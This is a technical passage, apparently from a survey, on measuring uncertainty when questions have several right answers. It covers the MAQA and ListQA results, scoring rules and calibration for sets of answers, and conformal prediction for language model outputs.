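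Suppression can also miss an answer that returns in different wording. When asked for several answers to the question of which religion has the largest population in Africa, Llama 3 8B listed "Christians" and "Christiany" [sic]. A program that counts distinct answers therefore has to group the items in a list by meaning, as semantic entropy does with separate responses. Models can also repeat items when a list is very long. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo gave models a list and asked for missing items, such as numbers absent from a shuffled range or further movies to recommend. With about 100 items in the prompt, the leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest items already on the list.

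### Asking for every answer

The original MAQA dataset, the source of the questions in MAQA\*, tests uncertainty scores on requests for complete lists. It has 2,042 questions, each with more than one right answer:

- 642 questions test world knowledge. Most are rewritten search queries with 4.5 right answers on average. Fifty have much longer lists, such as the members of the Commonwealth of Nations.
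- 400 questions test mathematics, for example by asking for every value of x that meets a condition.
- 1,000 questions test commonsense reasoning. Each contains 5 to 15 true-or-false questions, and the model must list the ones whose answer is true.

The researchers compared questions that have several answers with single-answer questions on similar subjects. For each answer in a list, they computed token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's distribution over the answer's first token, and they graded each answer separately. They also computed a consistency score, which is the average overlap between five sampled responses. For this score, they graded the list as a whole and counted it as correct if more than half of its items were correct.

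The table shows AUROC averaged over six open models for token entropy, and over three of those models plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for consistency. All of these models are now obsolete.

| Task | Token entropy, single-answer | Token entropy, multi-answer | Consistency, single-answer | Consistency, multi-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.927 | 0.913 |
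| Commonsense | 0.613 | 0.541 | 0.645 | 0.658 |
| Average | 0.664 | 0.612 | 0.787 | 0.781 |

Token entropy got worse on all three tasks. Consistency changed little on average, but it changed a lot for individual models. On world knowledge, it fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen1.5-7B but rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral-7B. A third method, in which the model states its confidence as a number, was weaker than consistency throughout, at 0.624 on single-answer questions and 0.594 on multi-answer ones. Most of the stated confidences were above 80 out of 100 for both kinds of question.

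Token entropy works less well because several first tokens can be right, as on "name one" questions. In three small models, the top token's probability fell by about one percentage point for each additional right answer. The combined probability of the top five tokens hardly changed, so the probability mostly moved among a few strong candidates. That is probably why entropy remained somewhat useful.

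The order of the items also affects the AUROC of token entropy. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to begin with the most probable and common answers, it rose from 0.730 to 0.749 on the rewritten search queries and from 0.601 to 0.786 on the 50 questions with long lists. With this ordering, an item's position indicates the model's confidence, which an arbitrary order would hide.

On the mathematics and commonsense questions, the models reasoned step by step before listing their answers. The probability of the top token was high for the first answer and rose for later ones, to more than 0.9 in some models. The researchers interpret this as growing overconfidence. But a model that has worked out its answers in the reasoning is mostly copying them when it writes the list, so a high probability at that point is not evidence that the reasoning was right. The probability would also rise somewhat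 without overconfidence. In the headache example, the top candidate has a probability of 0.6 at the first step and 0.75 at the second because ibuprofen is no longer available.

### Why complete lists behave differently

The steady results for consistency seem to conflict with the failures on "name one" questions, where semantic entropy was close to chance on MAQA\* and agreement between samples fell as the number of right answers grew. The results probably differ because a request for the complete list has only one right output, the full set.

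A model that knows the fire triangle consists of heat, fuel and oxygen may name each equally often when asked for one component, which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats. When asked for all the components, it always gives all three. If it orders them at random, the entropy is log 6, or 1.79 nats, over ordered lists but zero over sets. With sets as the classes, p\* puts all its probability on the full set, so the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(full set). The inequalities that Tomov and colleagues proved for single-answer questions then apply.

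This would also explain why the two scores behave differently on MAQA. Which right answer comes next affects token entropy but not the overlap between finished lists. In Llama 3 8B, consistency rose by about 0.3 percentage points with each additional right answer. When Wang and colleagues asked the similar Llama-3.1-8B for a single answer, agreement between samples fell as the number of right answers grew.

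This explanation is an inference that neither group of researchers tested. Their studies differ in more than the number of answers requested. Tomov and colleagues used different models and measured the distance from corpus frequencies, whereas the MAQA tests graded answers as right or wrong. The metric probably explains part of the contrast, since semantic entropy stayed well above chance when *Why Don't You Know?* graded "name one" answers for correctness. A cleaner test would ask the same models the same questions, requesting one answer in one condition and all answers in the other, and grade both for correctness.

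The main MAQA test also accepts incomplete lists, so a list of one right item passes even if five others are missing. The researchers did repeat the world-knowledge test for Llama 3 8B, grading each list by how many of the right answers it contained. Consistency had an AUROC of 0.845 on the rewritten search queries and 0.901 on the long lists. This fits the explanation, but the result comes from only one small model.

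Like semantic entropy, consistency between lists can't expose an error that the model repeats. When Llama 3 8B listed the Ivy League universities five times, it wrote "Cornerstone" instead of "Cornell" in four of the lists. The repeated mistake increased the overlap as much as a right answer would have. A model that always omits the same items also looks consistent.

Such omissions are probably common, because models often can't recall the full set. *Can LMs Store and Retrieve 1-to-N Relational Knowledge?* (Nagasawa, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2023) found in tests on artificial data that models could memorize several answers to a question individually but had difficulty learning to list them all. Newer models still struggle. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with 3 to 10 right answers each, such as which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a certain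 award. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and invented items, GPT-5.4 scored 36.5, the best result without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped every model tested with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

The models struggled mainly with recalling the answers rather than composing a list. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page that contained the answers, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 34.6 to 84.7. List length made only a modest difference. They checked the completeness of each reference list against a single Wikipedia table, so some items they counted as invented may have been right.

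Many requests for lists have no definite full set of answers. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent each of 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times for each of two countries, collecting 60,000 responses in July 2026. Two responses to the same request shared 60% of their combined items on average, and their first items differed 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those disagreements, both lists contained both first items, so comparing only the first items would exaggerate the difference. Objective prompts gave more stable lists than subjective ones, as one would expect if a definite set of right answers keeps lists alike.

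These systems search the web before answering, so the variation doesn't come from the language model alone. But pairs of ChatGPT responses with the same search query and the same cited sites had an average similarity of only 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same items in the same order.

A request for a fixed number of answers also differs from a request for all of them. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, which has more than three. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every response. Perplexity gave the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were right, but several different lists of three could be correct. When asked for three, a model that can name many folk sports may vary its lists for the same reason that it varies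 single answers.

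## What a set of answers must be scored on

Judging a model's list of answers requires probabilities for what is correct, rather than the probabilities the model assigns while writing the list, which measure what it is likely to write. When several answers can be correct at once, each probability of correctness applies to a set of answers.

With n candidate answers, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of right answers, from the empty set to all n candidates. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) frames the task as predicting a probability for each of these sets. Multi-label classification is the branch of machine learning in which one item, such as a photograph, can have several correct labels. Two drugs can both be right for a headache, but exactly one set contains all the right drugs and no others, so the probabilities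 of the sets sum to one.

For most questions, the correct set of answers is fixed. The probabilities describe a forecaster's uncertainty about that set, and an evaluator can check them over many questions.

A candidate's inclusion probability is the total probability of the sets that contain it. Ten candidates have ten inclusion probabilities but can form 1,024 sets, so very different distributions over sets can have the same inclusion probabilities.

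### Answers that depend on each other

Suppose two candidates, a and b, each have an inclusion probability of 0.5. They might be rival explanations, exactly one of which is right. They might be two brands of the same drug, so either both suit a patient or neither does. Or they might be unrelated.

| Right set | Exactly one is right | Both or neither | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
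| Only a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one is right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Someone who plans to try both candidates needs the last row, which the inclusion probabilities don't determine.

A common way to score a list with confidences is the average Brier score per answer. For K answers with stated confidences qᵢ, it is

(1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²,

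where yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use it to evaluate models that give several answers, and also as part of the reward for training them.

If both confidences are 0.5, every term is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the score is 0.25 in all three cases. Other confidences also give the same expected score in all three cases, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected value of each term. For example, if a forecaster states 0.8 for both answers, the expected score is 0.25 + (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.34 in each case. The average Brier score therefore rewards accurate inclusion probabilities but cannot measure whether a forecaster understands how the answers depend on each other.

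Scores for the whole distribution over sets can test this. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right. Three forecasters who all state inclusion probabilities of 0.5 would get these expected penalties:

| Forecast | Average Brier score per answer | Brier score over the four sets | Logarithmic score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is right | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
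| Both or neither | 0.25 | 1.50 | infinite |

### The best set depends on the measure

A forecaster who knows the exact distribution over sets still has to decide which answers to give. Suppose the candidates are a, b and c, and the right set is {a} with probability 0.4, {a, b} with probability 0.3 and {b, c} with probability 0.3. The inclusion probabilities are then 0.7 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.3 for c.

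The usual measures compare the set of answers given with the set of right answers. Let n be the number of candidates, s the number of answers given, r the number of right answers that exist, and h the number of right answers among those given. The table shows expected values, with the best in bold.

| Measure | Formula | {a} | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the sets are identical, otherwise 0 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0 |
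| Precision | h / s | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | (s + r − 2h) / n | 0.40 | **0.33** | 0.47 |
| F1 | 2h / (s + r) | 0.60 | **0.72** | 0.68 |
| Recall | h / r | 0.55 | 0.85 | **1.00** |

None of the other five sets does better on any measure. For example, the F1 of {a, b} is 2/3 if the right set is {a}, 1 if it is {a, b} and 1/2 if it is {b, c}, so its expected F1 is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.72.

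Exact match favors the most probable set. Precision is highest for the single most probable answer, because adding a less probable one lowers the average probability that a listed answer is correct. Recall never falls when the list grows, so listing everything maximizes it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so neither of these extremes always scores best. Hamming loss is the share of candidates that the forecaster misclassifies, and including every candidate with an inclusion probability above 0.5 minimizes it. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) points out that this rule works whether or not the labels are independent.

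Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the same set is best under both exact match and Hamming loss if the answers are independent, or if one set has a probability of at least 0.5. Neither condition holds in the example. When the best sets differ, the set with the lowest Hamming loss can have a chance of an exact match almost 0.5 below the highest available. The most probable set can have a Hamming loss that exceeds the minimum by almost (n − 2)/(n + 2) with n candidates, or 0.67 with ten.

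Choosing the most probable set can also reduce expected F1. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) show in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* that the reduction can be as large as 0.87 with ten candidates, and nearly 1 with very many. These are constructed worst cases, but real data show the same tendency. In the tests reported in *MLCBART* (2026), models that predicted all labels jointly did better on exact match, while models that predicted each label separately generally did better on Hamming loss.

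Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, questions the common practice of evaluating the same predictions with both exact match and F1. In his example, the most probable set has two labels and an expected F1 of 0.64, but giving only one of those labels raises the expected F1 to 0.67. A model may score worse on one measure because its answers were chosen to do well on another. The choice of measure should depend on the request. A person who wants one drug for a headache cares about precision, while a doctor who wants to rule out every dangerous cause of a symptom cares more about recall.

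### How much each measure needs to know

Inclusion probabilities are enough to find the best set for precision or Hamming loss, and to rank candidates. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that sorting by inclusion probability minimizes the expected number of pairs in which a wrong answer comes before a right one.

Exact match also requires knowing how the answers depend on each other. Wrongly treating a, b and c as independent would give {a, b} a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.29 and {a} a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20. One would then answer {a, b}, although {a} is more probable. Even with a good model of the joint distribution, finding the most probable of 2ⁿ sets can be a hard search problem, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains* (2026) addresses for models that choose labels one at a time.

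Expected F1 also depends on more than the inclusion probabilities. Waegeman and colleagues compare two distributions over four candidates, both with inclusion probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first, exactly one candidate is right, and the best choice is to give the most probable one, for an expected F1 of 0.5. In the second, half the time no candidate is right, and otherwise the first candidate is right together with one of the others. The best choice is to give no answer, which also has an expected F1 of 0.5 because an empty answer counts as perfect when nothing is right. Giving only the first candidate has an expected F1 of 0.33.

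F1 doesn't require the whole distribution, however. Let p(i, r) be the probability that candidate i is right *and* that there are exactly r right answers in total. The expected F1 of a nonempty set with s answers is then

Σ over the answers i in the set of Σ over r of 2p(i, r) / (s + r).

For a given set size s, each answer contributes separately to the expected F1, so the best set consists of the s candidates with the largest contributions. The best answer overall is whichever has the highest expected F1 among the best sets for each s from 1 to n and the empty answer, whose expected F1 is the probability that no answer is right. This takes at most n² + 1 numbers, so ten candidates require at most 101 instead of 1,023.

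In the example with three candidates, a is the only right answer with probability 0.4 and one of two right answers with probability 0.3. It therefore adds 2 × 0.4/3 + 2 × 0.3/4 = 0.42 to the expected F1 of any pair that includes it. Candidates b and c add 0.30 and 0.15, so the best pair is {a, b}, with the expected F1 of 0.72 found above.

Under the formula, an answer contributes less if it is right only when many others are too. In another of Waegeman and colleagues' examples, one of 12 candidates has an inclusion probability of 0.39 and is the only right answer whenever it is right. Another has an inclusion probability of 0.40 but is right only when at least five others are. The best set for F1 contains the first but not the second, so the common practice of sorting answers by confidence and cutting off the list at some point can miss the best set.

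In Waegeman and colleagues' experiments, their exact algorithm was not clearly better than approximate ones, because it had to estimate more quantities from limited data.

### Calibration of answers and of sets

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of calibration for ordinary classification. Top-label calibration covers only the most probable class, and class-wise calibration covers each class separately. Full calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right at once, which matters if a decision also depends on less likely outcomes.

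Puri and colleagues likewise compute a list's expected calibration error in three ways. One covers only the top answer, and another pools all the answers and their confidences. Neither requires an assumption about dependence, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if first answers given 0.5 confidence are right 70% of the time and second answers given 0.5 confidence are right 30% of the time, the pooled error is zero.

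The third measures the calibration of the whole set, where a set counts as correct if at least one of its answers is right. The model states no confidence for this event, so the researchers calculate one from the confidences of the individual answers:

- If only one answer can be right, the set's confidence is Σ qᵢ.
- If several answers can be right, it is 1 − (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − q_K).

The sum is exact when no two answers can both be right, and the product formula is exact when the answers are independent. Without either assumption, the chance that at least one answer is right can lie anywhere between the largest qᵢ and the sum, capped at 1. For three answers with confidences of 0.3, that chance is between 0.3 and 0.9, and it is 0.66 if the answers are independent.

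A set's confidence can be badly wrong even if the confidence in each answer is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model writes three programs for the same task, each with a 0.5 chance of working. If all three fail whenever the model has misunderstood the task and all three work otherwise, the chance that at least one works is 0.5. The product formula, which assumes the programs fail independently, gives 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

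The table shows Puri and colleagues' results for a model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to give three answers with confidences.

| Task | Error for top answer | Error for all answers | Error for set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, several right answers | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Programming, several right programs | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Trivia with missing information, one right answer | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

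The small error for sets of diagnoses suggests that assuming independence did little harm there, although errors in the confidences may have offset errors from the assumption. On the trivia questions, the model tended to make its three confidences sum to one, but fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. Adding the confidences also adds the overconfidence in each.

"At least one answer is right" is only one of several events for which a user might want a confidence. For the distribution with three candidates, the probabilities are:

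| Event | {a} | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one given answer is right | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Every given answer is right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No right answer is missing | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| The set is exactly right | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Calling a set of answers "90% reliable" means little without specifying which event occurs 90% of the time. This also applies to conformal prediction, which builds sets so that one such event occurs with a guaranteed frequency.

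*Learning to Calibrate and Rerank Multi-label Predictions* (Li, Pavlu and colleagues) aims for a calibrated probability that the predicted set is exactly right. An application could then accept high-confidence sets automatically and have a person check the rest.

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) raises two objections to this target. First, an exact match does not distinguish a nearly right set from a hopeless one. Second, multiplying the probabilities for the individual labels gives a vanishingly small result when there are many labels. In a dataset with 8,930 labels, a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right decision on every label gives the right set a probability of about 10⁻³⁹.

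That tiny number would be correct if the errors were independent. But if the classifier's errors always occurred together, all 8,930 decisions would be right 99% of the time. The inclusion probabilities are the same in both cases. One recent method accounts for dependence with copulas, functions that combine separate probabilities into a joint distribution, but it was validated on a dataset with only 20 labels.

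Another option, which doesn't need yes-or-no events, is to compare expected and actual loss, as Wang and Holmes propose, with 1 − F1 as the loss. If the forecast for {a, b} implies an expected F1 of 0.72, the average F1 over many such cases should be 0.72. This method gives partial credit to lists that are partly right, but it checks only the set that the model gives, so a forecast can pass while being wrong about other sets.

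### How many right answers there are

The expected number of right answers is the sum of all the candidates' inclusion probabilities, however the candidates depend on each other. In the example it is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6. The distribution of the number does depend on how the candidates are related. In the example, there is one right answer with probability 0.4 and there are two with probability 0.6. If the three candidates were independent, there would be an 8% chance of no right answer and a 13% chance of three, both of which are impossible here.

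In open-ended text, there may also be right answers that nobody has listed as candidates. Suppose a model gives ibuprofen and acetaminophen for a headache, and both are right. If no other drug is right, the list has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1. If 20 drugs are right, it has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. In both cases, the list's precision and the ideal confidence in each answer are 1. Confidence in the listed answers therefore does not indicate whether the list is complete.

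Methods that give a fixed number of answers don't require the model to estimate how many right answers exist. Puri and colleagues' main experiments always request three, so if a question has only one right answer, at least two of the three must be wrong. What they call coverage is the share of the given answers that are right, which is called precision here. It doesn't measure how many right answers are missing.

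Repeated sampling also doesn't show whether a set of answers is correct and complete. The Good–Turing estimate that McCabe and colleagues use predicts how many distinct meanings a model would eventually produce, but some of these may be wrong, and the model may never produce some of the right ones.

Evaluators have a similar problem, because recall, F1, exact match and completeness require a complete list of right answers. Precision and the calibration of single answers only require a judge to check each answer a model gives. Wang and colleagues cite "a great scientist in 2025" as a request for which listing every right answer is impractical. Even in domains where complete lists seemed possible, their automatic filters for popularity and validity removed 92.4% of the data before people checked the rest.

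Incomplete reference lists lower a model's score for giving right answers that the lists omit. If both a and b are right but the reference list contains only a, a model that gives both gets a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while a model that gives only a gets full marks. Proper scoring rules don't correct this. If reference lists omit 20% of right answers at random, the best confidence to state for an answer that is certainly right is 0.8, because the score depends on whether the answer is listed.

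### Scoring the whole distribution

Proper scoring rules for distributions over sets exist, and some researchers use them. In principle, one can treat each possible set as a class and apply the Brier or logarithmic score. *pRSL* (2021) evaluates multi-label classifiers by the joint log-likelihood of all labels, alongside Hamming loss and exact match. But it reports the median score over the test cases, and a proper score is only guaranteed to favor honest probabilities when it is averaged. If a set is right 70% of the time, a forecaster who claims to be certain of it gets a perfect median score, despite an infinite penalty in the other 30% of cases.

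Stating a probability for every set is impractical with more than a few candidates. Resin therefore lets a forecaster name only the k most probable sets with their probabilities. The evaluator divides the remaining probability equally among all other sets and then applies an ordinary proper score. In the example, a forecaster might state 0.4 for {a} and 0.3 for {a, b}. The other six sets then get 0.05 each, and the expected Brier score is 0.735. Adding {b, c} with its probability of 0.3 improves the score to 0.66. Resin proves that lengthening an accurate list never worsens the expected score, so forecasters who name different numbers of sets can be compared fairly.

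Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the unlisted sets requires knowing how many there are. The exact number hardly affects the Brier score once there are many sets, because each unlisted set gets almost no probability. It affects the logarithmic score much more. With 1,000 candidate answers there are 2^1000 possible sets, so if the remaining probability is 0.3 and an unlisted set is right, the penalty would be about 694 nats.

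Both scores also ignore overlap between sets, so a forecaster who is certain of a nearly right set gets the same penalty as one who is certain of a completely wrong one. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, use a family of scores that can take closeness into account. If d measures the distance between two outcomes, the penalty is

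average distance from the forecast to the truth − ½ × average distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

The first term penalizes probability placed on outcomes far from the truth. The second keeps forecasters from improving their score by being overconfident. For finite sets of outcomes, the score is strictly proper only if d meets a certain condition.

Hilfiker and colleagues developed their scores for finding a single point in a network, such as the source of an epidemic. They call the extension to several points a non-trivial open problem, because it involves distributions over all subsets of the network. For lists of answers with no network connecting them, d in the general formula should not be the number of answers on which two sets differ. The penalty would then reduce to the sum of the separate Brier scores, which does not measure dependence between the answers. In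 the example with two candidates of which exactly one is right, all three forecasts would score 0.5.

Using the square root of that number as the distance satisfies the condition. The same three forecasts then have expected penalties of 0.35 (exactly one is right), 0.43 (independent) and 0.65 (both or neither), so the honest forecast has the lowest. Near misses receive smaller penalties than complete failures. An evaluator could also estimate the penalty without evaluating all 2ⁿ sets, by sampling complete lists and measuring how far they are from the right set and from one another.

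*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) scores joint forecasts of several numbers by combining scores for the separate forecasts with a score for their dependence. The combined score is still strictly proper, but it assumes that the forecaster reports the full joint distribution, and a language model that writes a few lists does not.

Nobody appears to have used a strictly proper score to test a language model's distribution over sets of free-text answers. Such a test would need complete reference lists and a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing. It would also need a rule for counting overlapping answers, such as "a painkiller" and "ibuprofen", because any count of right answers depends on that rule.

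## Answer sets with a guaranteed chance of containing a right answer

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It uses questions with known answers to set a threshold on the score.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), it has four steps:

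1. Set aside n calibration questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score the right answer to each question, with higher scores for answers the model considers less likely. A simple score is one minus the answer's probability.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
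4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.75, the set contains every candidate with a probability of at least 0.25. On the Tylenol question, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the set contains only acetaminophen. On the headache question, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it contains ibuprofen and acetaminophen.

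The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If the new question is like the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold, even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces larger sets. With fewer than nine calibration questions, the position in step 3 exceeds the number of scores, so the set has to contain every candidate.

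This argument requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Randomly splitting one collection of questions meets this condition, but calibrating on trivia and then answering medical questions generally does not.

### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets always contain a right answer, the sets for the other 20% need to contain one only half the time. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% for each individual question without assumptions about the data. Guarantees for chosen groups of questions are possible but take more data.

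The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the true rate for the resulting threshold varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions. The share of sets that contained the right option was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at a target of 90%, a quarter of the English sets from one model, Qwen, contained every option. These sets can't be wrong, so they raised the average. Qwen's sets with a single option, which a user would probably trust most, were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

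### Sets of free-text answers

With free text, a program can't score every candidate because there are too many possible answers. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, gave the first full account of how to handle this. They calibrate the sampling procedure instead. The program samples one answer at a time and does the following:

1. It discards the answer if its length-adjusted probability is too low.
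2. It also discards the answer if its wording overlaps too much with an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise, it adds the answer to the set.
4. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

If each sample had a known, independent 0.3 chance of being right, seven samples would meet a 90% target, because the chance that all seven are wrong would be 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. In reality the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so the researchers use calibration questions to choose the thresholds for quality, overlap and stopping.

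For each combination of thresholds, the method counts the questions whose final set contains no acceptable answer, then tests whether the true failure rate could still exceed the target. With 100 questions and a target failure rate of 10%, a single combination passes if it has at most four failures. If the true rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur 2.4% of the time, while five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Testing many combinations requires a correction because some could pass by luck.

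This guarantee is stricter than split conformal prediction's. Under it, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions, at least 90% of new questions get a set with an acceptable answer. A guarantee that held only on average over calibration sets would allow nine failures in 100.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, using models that are now obsolete. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, using the answers' probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave sets less than half as large as taking a fixed number of samples. Most of this reduction seems to come from removing duplicates, because taking a fixed number of samples and removing duplicates gave sets of similar size.

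Later methods change parts of this design. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) scores answers using the model's internal state, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates a family of output distributions instead of a stopping rule.

### When the right answer never appears

A set built from samples can't include an answer that the model never gave. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how much this matters for three small models on six datasets. Each model wrote five clarified versions of every question and answered each version ten times. The target was for 90% of sets to contain the reference answer. These are five of the 18 results:

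| Model and dataset | Reference among the samples | Reference in the set | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| Ministral-3-8B, AmbigQA | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, SimpleQA | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

Only two of the 18 combinations reached 90%. In 16 of the 18, the sets contained the reference answer as often as the samples did, so a looser threshold would not have helped. Small sets could also be unreliable. Gemma's sets for SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, averaged fewer than two answers but contained the reference only about a fifth of the time. In a separate comparison, a larger model helped somewhat, with the reference among the samples for 66% of questions with Qwen3-32B and 61% with Qwen3-8B.

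One response is to guarantee only an error rate that is achievable with the available samples. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable error rate by dividing the number of calibration questions with no acceptable sample by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration questions. If there are 20 such questions out of 99, the estimate is 20%. The paper's rule for choosing the threshold counts one extra failure, so the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 21%.

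The experiments tested five models on six datasets, with 20 samples per question. The share of sets with an acceptable answer generally fell short of the target when the chosen error rate was below the estimated minimum, and met it otherwise. More samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less. Changing how answers were scored affected the size of the sets but hardly affected whether the share met the target.

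*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a label for "everything else", which counts as correct when the right answer is not among the samples. A set with this label can't be wrong, but it tells the user little, so the method tries to use the label rarely. It estimates the probability of unseen answers as the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If ten samples give one answer six times, another three times and a third once, the estimate is 0.1. The method also estimates how much one more sample would reduce this probability, and stops sampling when the expected reduction is too small.

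On math word problems with a 95% target, 16% of the sets needed the label. When the researchers added the label to an older method, conformal language modeling, and matched the number of samples, 70% of its sets needed it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which wasn't designed for such a label.

The estimate is zero when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample. In Azizi's tests, the estimate was barely better than chance at detecting that the reference was missing, with an AUROC of 0.55. A rule based on it abstained on 88% of questions to reach the target. A detector trained for this purpose had an AUROC of 0.78 and abstained on 46% of questions, but the reference was missing for only 57% of those.

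Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would include the reference. For the questions it selected, the sets contained the reference 74% of the time on average, versus 65% for all questions. This is still well below 90%, partly because some of the selected questions had no matching sample.

### Several right answers

A set that contains the one reference answer may omit other right answers or include wrong ones. South Africa's capitals are Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein. If the reference answer is Pretoria, the set "Pretoria, Johannesburg" counts as a success, although it omits two capitals and Johannesburg isn't one. The set "Cape Town, Bloemfontein" contains only right answers but counts as a failure because it lacks Pretoria.

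If the calibration data list every right answer, a researcher can choose to guarantee either at least one right answer or all of them. On the headache question, ibuprofen has a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and acetaminophen has a score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The set contains at least one of them if the threshold is at least 0.4, and both if it is at least 0.7. Calibrating on each question's lowest score for a right answer guarantees at least one right answer at the chosen rate, and calibrating on the highest guarantees all of them at that rate. The rank argument works in both cases because each question contributes a single score.

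*Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) instead adds up the frequencies of all right options before scoring a calibration question. This doesn't guarantee that a set contains a right option. Suppose that every calibration question has the same probabilities as the headache question, and the score is one minus the frequency:

| Calibration score | Threshold | Set for a new headache question |
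|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of a right answer | 0.4 | Ibuprofen |
| Highest score of a right answer | 0.7 | Ibuprofen, acetaminophen |
| One minus the combined frequency | 0.1 | Empty |

The last set is empty because neither drug reaches a frequency of 0.9 on its own. We could combine the two drugs for a new question as well only if we already knew that both were right.

When experts disagree about which labels are right, a researcher can draw one expert's label at random for each calibration question. The sets then contain a randomly chosen expert's label at the target rate. But this method gives more weight to popular labels, as corpus frequencies do. If nine experts in ten recommend ibuprofen and one recommends acetaminophen, a set containing only ibuprofen will include the chosen expert's label 90% of the time. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared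 conformal sets for medical images with the labels that several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

### Limiting omissions and false inclusions

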